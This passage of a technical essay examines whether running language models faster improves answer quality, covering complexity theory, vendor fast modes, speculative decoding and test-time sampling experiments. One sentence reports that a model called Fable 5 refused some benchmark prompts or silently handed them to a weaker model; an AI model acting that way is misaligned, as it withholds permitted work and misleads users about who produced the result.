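Suppose each lookup in the example takes one token and the answer is due in two minutes. At 50 tokens per second the model can make 6,000 lookups, and at 100 tokens per second it can make 12,000. If the model used the best strategy, doubling the output speed would raise accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100%. Adding machines that each write 50 tokens per second would produce more chains that all stop too early.

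Without the deadline, the slower machine gets the same result in four minutes. Speed also doesn't help if the limit is on tokens instead of time. A service that cuts every chain off at 6,000 tokens would fail as often at 100 tokens per second as at 50.

Most jobs mix serial and parallel work. Amdahl's law, which Liu and colleagues cite, gives the gain from *m* machines when a share *s* of the work is serial:

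speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

If 10% of a job is serial, 100 machines finish it about nine times as fast as one, and adding more machines can never make it more than ten times as fast. A machine that is twice as fast halves the time for both the serial and the parallel parts.

### Unproved assumptions and tasks that split

Nobody has proved that NC is smaller than P, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or that TC⁰ does not contain L. Liu and colleagues concede that their distinction would not hold if their assumption were false. Most theorists would be surprised if it were, so relying on it is probably not the argument's most serious weakness.

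A greater difficulty is that "serial" has two meanings in these papers. The graph task is not inherently serial by Liu and colleagues' definition. Its links have no direction, and a computer can solve connectivity in such graphs with logarithmic memory, which puts the problem in L and therefore in NC. Many processors could solve it in few rounds if they exchanged results after each one, which independent samples don't do. The theorem thus counts against parallel sampling, but not against a system that divides a task among several workers and combines their results.

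It can also be hard to tell by inspection whether a task can be split into parts that run in parallel. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) proposes running a short computer program as a serial task. The program's instructions can jump ahead depending on earlier results, so nobody knows whether an instruction will run until the previous one has finished. But if the program has three registers (memory slots) of fixed size, parallel processors could tabulate what each part does from every possible state, then join the tables in pairs. That makes the task parallel by the formal definition. With 32-bit registers, however, each table would need about 10²⁹ entries, so in practice the program still has to run step by step.

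A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in most of the instances that people meet. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a result about average cases. Its main task is to combine a random list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and name the final orientation. If TC⁰ fails to contain NC¹ at every sufficiently large input length, no fixed number of passes through a transformer can do noticeably better on long lists than guessing, which is right 1.67% of the time. This problem is also in NC, since helpers could combine the rotations in pairs.

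Small transformers trained to write down every intermediate orientation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When this chain of orientations was replaced with meaningless text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Without any chain, networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, so deeper networks handled longer lists before failing. Networks trained to write down only some of the intermediate orientations did no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because a four-layer network can combine several rotations in one pass. The cause is more likely to be training.

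A long chain doesn't guarantee correct steps, even in larger models. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, named the right orientation 62% of the time for 4 rotations and 29% for 8, even with its full chain. The theorems, by contrast, describe a transformer that executes every step correctly. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects its errors, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right 37% of the time and one of 1,000 steps only 0.004%. Faster hardware wouldn't reduce these errors unless the model used the extra tokens it could generate in the same time to check its work.

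The proportion of serial work in ordinary mathematics is unknown. He et al. found that replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models on 500 competition problems by 52 to 60 percentage points, to 13–33%. These models evidently depend on their chains for most problems. That doesn't prove the problems require long chains, since a different model might solve more of them in one pass.

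Many useful tasks also suit parallel output. Liu and colleagues exclude problems thought to lie outside P, where the main difficulty is often the number of possibilities. Finding a forgotten six-digit code, for example, means trying up to a million combinations, and a thousand machines can split them up and finish in a thousandth of the time. Liu and colleagues also accept that a parallel method may solve most practical cases of a serial problem, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. Experiments with fixed budgets are therefore needed to determine whether long chains beat many samples on realistic tasks.

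### Whether speed alone makes a better thinker

The dispute over speed and quality predates today's language models. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs faster, which he called weakly superhuman, from a strongly superhuman one. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone had cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, so on this view the value of extra steps depends on the program that uses them.

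Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence gets its power from combining many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom matches speed to long sequences of steps and a collective to work that divides into parts, much as complexity theory does. He thinks quality may matter most where a problem has many interdependent parts and nobody can check a partial solution separately. He also argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two, which would make speed an indirect route to quality.

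The AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If a computer ran a whole simulated society and its surroundings faster, the inhabitants would notice no change, because everything they could measure themselves against would speed up too. Speed gives an advantage only relative to something that doesn't speed up, such as a rival or a deadline. Hutter adds that more computation improves decisions only if the algorithm uses it well. Some algorithms keep improving with more time, while others level off below the best possible result. His theoretical design, AIXI, would make optimal decisions in any environment but would need infinite computation.

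The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could be qualitatively superior to a human one, because humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On his view, another mind could exceed a human one only in speed and memory, and technology can give people more of both. Vinge's dog would not be a counterexample, because Deutsch doesn't regard dogs as universal explainers, and speeding up a dog's mind would not make it one.

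But universality concerns what a mind can do eventually, and methods differ enormously in how long they take. A computer checking whether a 100-digit number is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root would need up to about 10⁵⁰ divisions. At a trillion per second, that would take 10³⁸ seconds, while a modern primality test takes less than a second on a laptop. Both methods run on the same universal machine, but no realistic increase in speed would make trying every divisor practical. Deutsch could answer that a universal explainer can discover the better test, but the discovery takes time, and some minds may make it much sooner than others.

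Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that transformers are universal in a narrower sense. For any polynomial-time algorithm, some set of parameters can run it if the chain of thought is long enough. A model in use has one fixed set of parameters, and running it faster doesn't change which algorithms it has learned. Qwen3-32B usually failed to follow eight rotations even with its full chain of thought, although the task needed only eight correct steps.

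## Services that run the same model faster

Several companies sell one model at two or more speeds, so the theory can be compared with real services. If the model and everything else except speed stay the same, any difference in answer quality would come from speed, and there should be none without a deadline. It is hard to confirm that nothing else has changed, especially when the figures come from companies that sell the faster service.

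### Fast mode and Ultrafast

According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, some Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, can run at up to 2.5 times their usual output speed for a higher price per token. Anthropic describes this as the same model with "a faster inference configuration" and says its intelligence and capabilities do not change. For the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic also said that the weights (the model's parameters) were the same. It doesn't explain what the faster configuration is. It may use smaller batches, which would also explain the higher price.

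These services generate tokens faster but don't shorten the wait for the first token, so short answers benefit less. Suppose the first token takes 2 seconds and the model then writes 50 tokens per second. At 2.5 times that speed, an answer of 100 tokens takes 2.8 seconds instead of 4, which is 1.4 times as fast. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 82 seconds instead of 202, which is almost 2.5 times as fast.

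OpenAI's *Fast mode* similarly offers up to 2.5 times standard speed. OpenAI announced a faster tier, Ultrafast, on August 13 in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Ultrafast ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second for a small group of customers. OpenAI said this was up to 14 times standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

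The speed came from chips made by Cerebras. An ordinary GPU reads the model's parameters from separate memory chips. Cerebras uses a whole silicon wafer as one processor, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its computing cores. Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. This doesn't require changing the model, and Cerebras (2026) states that the weights, precision and reasoning settings are the same as in the standard service.

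Ultrafast now refers to more than one combination of model and hardware. In September OpenAI extended it to the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) reports up to 350 tokens per second for GPT-6.1 Sol, eight times the standard speed, at six times the standard price. The Astra version runs on NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026). A quality test of the August service may therefore not apply to these later ones.

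### Who tested the quality

Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs, financial models and engineering reports. Both versions ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at medium reasoning effort. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality.

That is the right comparison, but it comes from the company that sells the chips. In its later post, Cerebras calls the tasks a "quality-matched sample" without defining the term. If Cerebras kept only tasks on which the two versions did equally well, the sample could not have revealed a loss of quality. Suppose the standard version passes 80 tasks out of 100 and the fast version passes 70, and both pass the same 65. Their scores on those 65 tasks are identical, although the fast version is ten points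 worse overall.

Cerebras also ran Sol Ultrafast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, but its August 13 comparison was with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sol finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with accuracy that Cerebras calls comparable. The models ran on different days and in different agent software. Both used a setting called "xhigh", which may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If it passed on prompts here too, part of its result came from Opus 4.8. The comparison may help customers choose between the two products, but it can't show whether speeding up Sol changes its answers.

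In *Codex vs Claude*, the software company Lansweeper independently tested OpenAI's Fast mode by having GPT-5.6 Sol repair contradictory documentation in a small code repository. The code was already correct, and the model had to leave it unchanged. Lansweeper used a ten-point rubric to score each attempt. It kept the agent, task and reasoning effort the same and ran each setup five times, through both a subscription and the API.

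| Access | Average time, standard | Average time, fast | Average score, standard | Average score, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | 87.6 s | 64.0 s | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| API | 49.7 s | 25.5 s | 9.6 | 9.0 |

Fast mode scored slightly higher through the subscription and slightly lower through the API. Lansweeper treats both differences as noise, which seems right. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two five-run averages has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. A real loss of half a point could therefore go undetected. Lansweeper also couldn't confirm that OpenAI had served every "fast" request at the higher speed. The test didn't include Ultrafast, so Cerebras's claim about that mode remains unchecked.

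### Why 14 times the token speed gave 5.6 times the task speed

A working agent does more than write. It also reads files, runs programs and waits for the network. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), estimates the duration of a coding task as a sum of four parts:

duration = output tokens ÷ output speed + input tokens ÷ reading speed + tool time + network time

Suppose that Ultrafast shortens only the first part. If *g* is the share of the standard version's time that goes on generating tokens, then by Amdahl's law

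1 ÷ 5.6 = (1 − g) + g ÷ 14

which gives *g* = 0.885. If the full factor of 14 applied, about 88% of the time therefore went on generating tokens. For a task that takes an hour at standard speed, the times are as follows.

| | Standard | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|
| Generating tokens | 53.1 min | 3.8 min |
| Everything else | 6.9 min | 6.9 min |
| Total | 60.0 min | 10.7 min |

The share of total time spent on work other than writing tokens rises from 12% to 65%, so further increases in output speed would save little. Even if the model wrote its tokens instantly, the task would run only 8.7 times as fast as it does at standard speed.

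The 88% is an estimate because it assumes tokens came 14 times as fast, which is the maximum, and the average during the test may have been lower. If tokens came only eight times as fast, *g* would be 94%. The calculation also assumes that both versions wrote the same number of tokens. Lansweeper's API result is similar. Fast mode made the task 1.95 times as fast, so if tokens came 2.5 times as fast, generation took 81% of the time without fast mode.

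When generation is this fast, the other delays become worth shortening. When OpenAI launched Codex-Spark, it also cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80% and halved the time to the first token. Changes like these can speed up any model and do not affect its reasoning.

### Speculative decoding

Operators can also speed up a model on ordinary hardware. Speculative decoding relies on the fact that a model can process existing tokens in a single pass. A smaller model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. One round works like this:

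1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, say four. The software records the probability *q* that the draft model gave to each possible token at each position.
2. The large model processes the four tokens in one pass. This produces the probability *p* that the large model itself gives to each possible token at each position.
3. The software goes through the four tokens from left to right. It accepts a token with probability *p* ÷ *q*, or always if *p* is at least as large as *q*.
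4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability, in proportion to the shortfall *p* − *q*.
5. If it accepts all four, it draws a fifth token from the large model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already produced.

Each round therefore adds between one and five tokens to the text. The acceptance rule ensures that these tokens have exactly the same probabilities as they would under the large model. In the earlier example, the model gives "subtract" a probability of 0.6 and "add" 0.3. Suppose "divide" has the remaining 0.1 and the draft model prefers "add".

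| Next word | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Proposed and accepted | Added as a replacement | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| add | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| divide | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "add" half the time, and the software accepts it in 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of those cases, so it rejects "add" in 20% of all cases. "Subtract" is the only word with a shortfall, so it replaces every rejected "add", and its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

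The same holds for any probabilities. The chance that a token is proposed and accepted is the smaller of *p* and *q*. If *p* is larger, replacements supply exactly the missing *p* − *q*, because the total chance of a rejection equals the sum of these shortfalls over all tokens. Every token therefore has probability *p* given the text before it, and every complete answer has the same probability as under ordinary sampling. Pass@1, coverage and the result of a majority vote stay the same on average, although individual runs will still differ by chance.

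A poor draft model affects only the speed of the output. If the software accepts each proposed token with a probability of 80%, a round of four proposals yields 3.4 tokens on average. If each draft token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the text appears about 2.8 times as fast, compared with only about 1.4 times at an acceptance rate of 40%. The two models can run on different hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an NVIDIA design in which one kind of chip runs the draft model and a GPU checks the proposals.

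The guarantee covers only the exact acceptance rule. A looser rule that keeps any token to which the large model gives a reasonably high probability would accept more proposals and run faster, but it would change the probabilities, and only a test could show whether the answers got worse. Rounding can also change the probabilities slightly, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order when they process several tokens together. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, but there is no obvious reason it would favour wrong answers.

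### Speed from a changed model

Other methods gain speed by changing the model, so they may also change its answers. The simplest is to use a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, also on Cerebras chips. OpenAI claims "strong performance" on two software engineering benchmarks in a fraction of the larger model's time, which is a weaker claim than equal performance. By default, Spark also makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks, so it saves some time by skipping checks that might have caught a mistake.

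Lansweeper's test gives an idea of how much worse a cheaper model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 9.0 out of 10, while Luna, the economy model of the same family, averaged 7.2, with individual runs scoring between 5 and 10. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 averaged 7.0 and Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.0. But Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, averaged 9.8 and was ten seconds faster than Sol. Five runs of one small task are poor evidence that Terra is better, but they do suggest that a cheaper model can do a particular job just as well.

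Lowering the precision of the parameters from 16 bits to 8 halves the data that the chip must read for each token, which can nearly double the output speed where reading is the bottleneck. It also halves the fast memory needed to store the parameters. Tom's Hardware estimates that a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 of NVIDIA's new inference chips at 8 bits, so at 16 bits it would need about 124.

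The rounding shifts the model's probabilities slightly, and a short test may not reveal the damage. Suppose it reduces the share of correct reasoning steps from 99.9% to 99.8% and the model never corrects its errors. The chance that a chain of ten steps is entirely right then falls from 99% to 98%, a difference few benchmarks could detect. For a chain of 1,000 steps, it falls from 37% to 14%. A test of reduced precision should therefore include problems that need long chains of thought. The actual loss depends on the model and the rounding method and can be too small to matter.

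Diffusion language models fill in many tokens in each pass instead of writing them in order. The choice of one token can't depend on the others filled in during the same pass. Suppose the answer to a problem is 467, each digit is a token, and a model gives 467 and 533 a probability of one half each. A model that writes in order picks 4 or 5 first and then completes the matching number, so it is right half the time. A model that draws all three digits separately in one pass has eight equally likely results. It writes 467 only one time in eight, and three quarters of its answers are numbers such as 463 that the other model would never write.

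Later passes may repair such mismatches, and filling in fewer tokens per pass prevents many of them, but both reduce the speedup. Speculative decoding also processes several tokens at once, but it avoids this problem because the large model checks each token based on all the ones before it. Diffusion is also subject to the theoretical limit on serial problems that Liu and colleagues proved.

### How to separate speed from quality

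A model can finish a task sooner by writing fewer tokens, even if its output speed is the same. In a test by the software company GitLab on its internal coding benchmark, a typical run of GPT-6 Astra finished 43.4% sooner than one of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Astra look 1.8 times as fast if only the times were reported. But Astra also used 42.7% fewer tokens, so nearly all of the time saved came from writing less, and the output speed was about the same. Astra also solved fewer of the tasks, 63.3% compared with 76.7% for Sol.

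A fair comparison of two speeds needs the following steps:

1. **Hold the model and its settings fixed.** Both arms need the same weights, precision, reasoning effort, prompts, tools and token limits. Reasoning effort is easy to overlook because lowering it also makes a model respond sooner. Anthropic offers it as a separate setting from fast mode, and users can combine the two.
2. **Check which speed each request received.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drops to standard speed when a user reaches the fast mode limit. OpenAI may do the same when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. In both companies' APIs, the response includes a field with the speed or tier that the request actually got. Lansweeper had to discard its first comparison because the jobs labelled "subscription" had in fact gone through the API.
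3. **Record the score, the number of tokens and the time separately for every task.** If only the output speed has changed, the first two should stay the same on average.
4. **Run each arm several times, alternating between them.** Changes in server load or updates to the model then affect both arms. An early sample of three Fast mode runs at Lansweeper scored a perfect 10 each time, but the five runs that replaced it ranged from 8 to 10.
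5. **Keep the load comparable.** Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on NVIDIA's new inference hardware, against 870 for the next-fastest public service. The first figure comes from a private service handling one request at a time, while the public services were sharing their machines among many customers.
6. **Look for timeouts.** If the test stops every task after 30 minutes, a task that takes an hour at standard speed and 11 minutes on Ultrafast will fail in the slow arm only. The faster service then appears to reason better when it merely finished.

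Those extra successes would be a benefit in a real job with a 30-minute deadline. They should still be counted separately, as should any gain from spending the saved time on more reasoning.

Even a careful test has a margin of error. If the standard and fast versions each answer 2,500 questions once and get about half right, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,500) = 0.01, or one percentage point. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 1.41 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±2.8 points. If the standard version scored 50% and the fast one 48%, the result would be compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of nearly five points. With only 200 questions, the margin would be ±9.8 points.

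Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the margin of error, because hard questions then lower both scores. If attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range that Bay and Yearick found, comparing the versions question by question reduces the margin from ±2.8 to ±2.0 points, and running each version four times reduces it further, to ±1.0. No number of runs can prove that the loss is exactly zero, so a tester should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and run enough attempts to rule it out.

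## Experiments with many samples and one submitted answer

With a faster service, a user can draw more samples in the same time. How much this helps depends on how the system selects the one answer to submit.

### What 250 attempts achieved in 2024

SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 real issues reported in public software projects. The model has to edit the code so that the project's tests pass. Brown and colleagues gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 250 independent attempts at each issue. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80. A single attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

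The 56% is a coverage figure, because the same tests selected and graded the successful attempts. A developer with a new bug usually has no such tests yet. On mathematics problems, which had no tests to run, extra samples barely improved the submitted answers. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so conversion fell from 49% to 42%. Results from both selection methods levelled off within the first few hundred samples.

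Later models do far better than 56% on similar tasks with one attempt. In February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks from the same source, was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The two sets contain different tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The newer score is also unreliable. OpenAI dropped the benchmark, partly because its problems and solutions had leaked into training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models most often failed, and at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Even so, improvements in models since 2024 have probably raised scores on such tasks more than making 250 attempts did for the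 DeepSeek model.

### Weak models and incomplete tests

An experimenter who uses the same tests to choose and grade answers can't detect wrong solutions that pass them. Stroebl and colleagues therefore used two sets of tests. HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short programming tasks with a few tests per task, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. The researchers accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct. Most models generated at least 200 solutions per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

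Across the Llama 3.1 models, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy fell. For several weak models, the highest accuracy that resampling could reach was lower than the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o. Tasks with especially poor tests caused most of the effect.

They then gave each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If no solution passed, the reward was 0. They shuffled the 200 solutions for each task 1,000 times and recorded the average reward for every possible limit on the number of attempts. The best limit was often five or fewer. For some weak models and high penalties it was zero, meaning the model was best left unused.

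The zero follows from arithmetic. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, submitting an answer that passed is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for *c* = 1, 80% for *c* = 4 and 89% for *c* = 8. A weak model may be below the threshold even on its first attempts.

The wrong solutions that passed were also harder to read. For example, they followed the prompt's naming rules less often. All of these results come from short functions and human-written tests. Stroebl and colleagues leave open what happens when a model also writes the tests.

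### Five cheap models with every call charged

Running tests takes little compute, but asking a model to choose among answers can take as much as generating another one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, counted the compute used for choosing. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line jobs. They fixed the list before testing any methods on it, so they could not pick tasks that favoured extra sampling.

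They tested five low-priced reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model, answered each task once for comparison. On mathematics and programming, the cheap models worked in up to four ways:

- **One attempt**, with an allowance of 131,072 tokens.
- **Two samples and a fixed rule.** In mathematics the rule is a majority vote. In programming, the system submits the program that passes more of the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs printed with the problem.
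- **Three samples and a judge.** The same model reads all three and names one.
- **Revision.** The model criticizes its answer and, unless it finds no fault, rewrites it.

For any method that submits one of its samples, Yang and colleagues use the identity

accuracy = coverage × conversion

For example, GLM-5 solved 66 of the 100 programming problems with a single attempt. With three samples, it wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems (88% coverage), but with the judge it submitted a correct one for only 55 (62.5% conversion). The drop from 66 to 55 came from poor selection, although accuracy alone would suggest that extra sampling had made GLM-5 worse at programming.

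### Programming: a judge that returned nothing

Across the five models and 100 problems, two samples with the public examples turned 31 failures into successes and no successes into failures, an average gain of 6.2 percentage points. Three samples with a judge turned 18 failures into successes and 61 successes into failures, an average loss of 8.6 points.

In 56 of those 61 cases, the record contained no valid choice, so the system submitted nothing, even if it had a correct program. Few of the 61 came from the judge picking a wrong program. Yang and colleagues later tried other rules on the saved samples. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved.

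| Model | One attempt | Coverage of three samples | Judge | Judge with fallback | Public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 83 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 88 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 94 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 93 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Total (of 500) | 419 | 457 | 376 | 437 | 453 |

The fallback rule submits the first non-empty program whenever the judge returns nothing usable. That alone turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6, with the same samples and at the same cost. Choosing by public examples did better, submitting a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where at least one sample was correct. Leaving out the judge also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. In the 98 cases where the samples included both correct and incorrect programs, choosing by public examples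 produced a correct submission 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with fallback.

Most of the benefit came from the second sample. Using the public examples to choose between only the first two of the three programs gave 448 successes, and including the third added five.

These results don't conflict with Stroebl and colleagues' warning about incomplete tests. Conversion leaves out the 43 cases with no correct program on record, in which the system can only submit a wrong program or nothing. SELF-POT scores both as zero. If submitting a wrong program did more harm than submitting nothing, the rule that always submits something would look worse.

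The gains also did not make the other models better value for money. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 problems with one attempt at each, at $0.013 per problem. GPT-OSS-120B needed two samples and $0.052 per problem to solve 97. Opus 5.5 officially solved 93 at $0.028 per problem, but six of its seven failures occurred because the test machine lacked a software library. With the library installed, it also solved 99.

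### Mathematics: more samples or a better model

Mathematics problems have no public examples, so the submitted answer had to be chosen by voting or by the judge. With three samples and the judge, four of the five models improved, and the average gain across all five was 4.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, rising from 76.7% to 86.7%, while its cost rose from $0.051 to $0.176 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher in a single attempt, at 95.0%, and cost less, at $0.103.

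On these figures, each additional problem that Flash solved through sampling cost about $1.25, while switching from Flash to Opus cost about $0.28 per additional problem solved. Better selection wouldn't have closed the gap, since Flash's three samples included a right answer to only 90% of the problems. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which brings sampling with Flash down to $0.088 per task, cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

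The judge added little to a simple vote. Of Yang and colleagues' 292 complete sets of three samples, 209 contained a right answer. The judge submitted 185 right answers, or 186 with the fallback rule. A majority vote would have submitted 182, a difference that could be due to chance, and would have cost 12% to 21% less. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 30 problems with a judge and 31 with a single attempt, although its samples included right answers to 38. The judge chose a wrong answer in all eight missed cases, so a fallback rule couldn't have helped.

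### Agents and self-revision

An agent's actions change its environment, so the system can't always discard a bad attempt and draw another. Yang and colleagues had the models write two or four plans, choose one and carry it out. On the app workflows, this lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four. Much of the loss came from runs that failed before the model took any action. MiniMax M2.5 failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 159 of 160 workflows, so its result is no evidence about whether comparing plans helps. Flash, which usually got through the procedure, increased its completed workflows from 78 to 82 with two plans and 81 with four, while Opus completed 148 in single attempts.

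Stopping every two steps to review progress hurt results more. Flash completed only 55 workflows with these reviews. It failed 34 that it had completed without them and completed 11 that it had failed without them. On the command-line jobs, neither extra plans nor reviews raised any model's score.

Revising mathematics answers and programs changed almost nothing. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B had room for a full critique, which gave 320 cases. Two wrong or missing answers became right, and two right answers were lost. One gain replaced an answer that had been cut off, and one loss occurred because the critique used up its tokens and the software discarded a correct program. In the other two cases, revision corrected one completed answer and made another wrong.

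Revision gains little when a model is already accurate, as Yang and colleagues' formula for the change in accuracy makes clear:

change = (1 − p)·r − p·d

Here *p* is the accuracy before revision, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains nine percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses 0.9, because it gains one point from corrected answers and loses 1.9 from spoiled ones.

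SELF-POT's main weakness is that each model tried each task only once with each method, so the experiment can't measure how much the results would vary between runs. Yang and colleagues made 44 comparisons with single attempts, and five differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only one of the five was a gain, with GLM-5 solving 15 more programming problems when it used two samples. Flash's improvement in mathematics was not significant after the correction. Yang and colleagues also devised the fallback rule after the test, although it is simple enough that they probably didn't tailor it to the data. The experiment used at most three samples per task, so it can't show the effect of using 100.

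### Questions that need only a few samples

Experimenters usually draw the same number of samples for every question. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how wasteful this is, using four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, seven datasets and up to 128 samples per question. For each dataset, they found the smallest number of samples that maximizes overall accuracy, and for each question, the smallest number that maximizes accuracy on that question. They did this for majority voting, a reward model and a perfect verifier, giving 84 cases in total.

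In 79 of the 84 cases, the shared number of samples was larger than the average number a question needed, and in 78 it was more than twice as large. When Qwen3-4B answered a set of 500 mathematics problems by voting, the average question needed 6% of the shared number.

As the number of samples grew, the questions fell into five groups: those the model always got right, those it always got wrong, those where accuracy rose toward 100%, those where it fell toward zero, and those with no clear trend. Questions with rising accuracy gain the most from extra samples and need the most, so they determine how many samples are used for every question in the dataset. On questions with falling accuracy, each extra sample lowers accuracy further. This happens, for example, when the answer is chosen by majority vote and the model's most probable answer is wrong.

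The waste comes partly from how the numbers are defined. A question that the model never solves counts as needing one sample, since no number does better, and a tiny final improvement on the dataset can raise the shared number a lot. In five cases, all with the reward model, the pattern reversed and the shared number was smaller than the average question needed, presumably because more samples gave the reward model more chances to choose badly on other questions.

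A system could save computation by varying the number of samples per question. Three researchers trained a small predictor that reads the model's internal state before it starts to answer and estimates how many samples the question will need. This cut time and memory by more than half, while accuracy changed by less than 2%.

### When a model rates its own samples

The judge in SELF-POT made one decision. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested whether more judging would help. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote 128 answers to each problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. The model that wrote the answers then repeatedly rated them in new random groups of four, and the system submitted the answer with the highest average rating.

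Rating answers side by side worked as well as or better than rating them one at a time. But even with more rounds, accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below coverage. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy also levelled off, at about nine points below coverage.

To find the cause, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If *m* is the chance that the wrong one gets at least as high a rating, then

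m = m² + m(1 − m)

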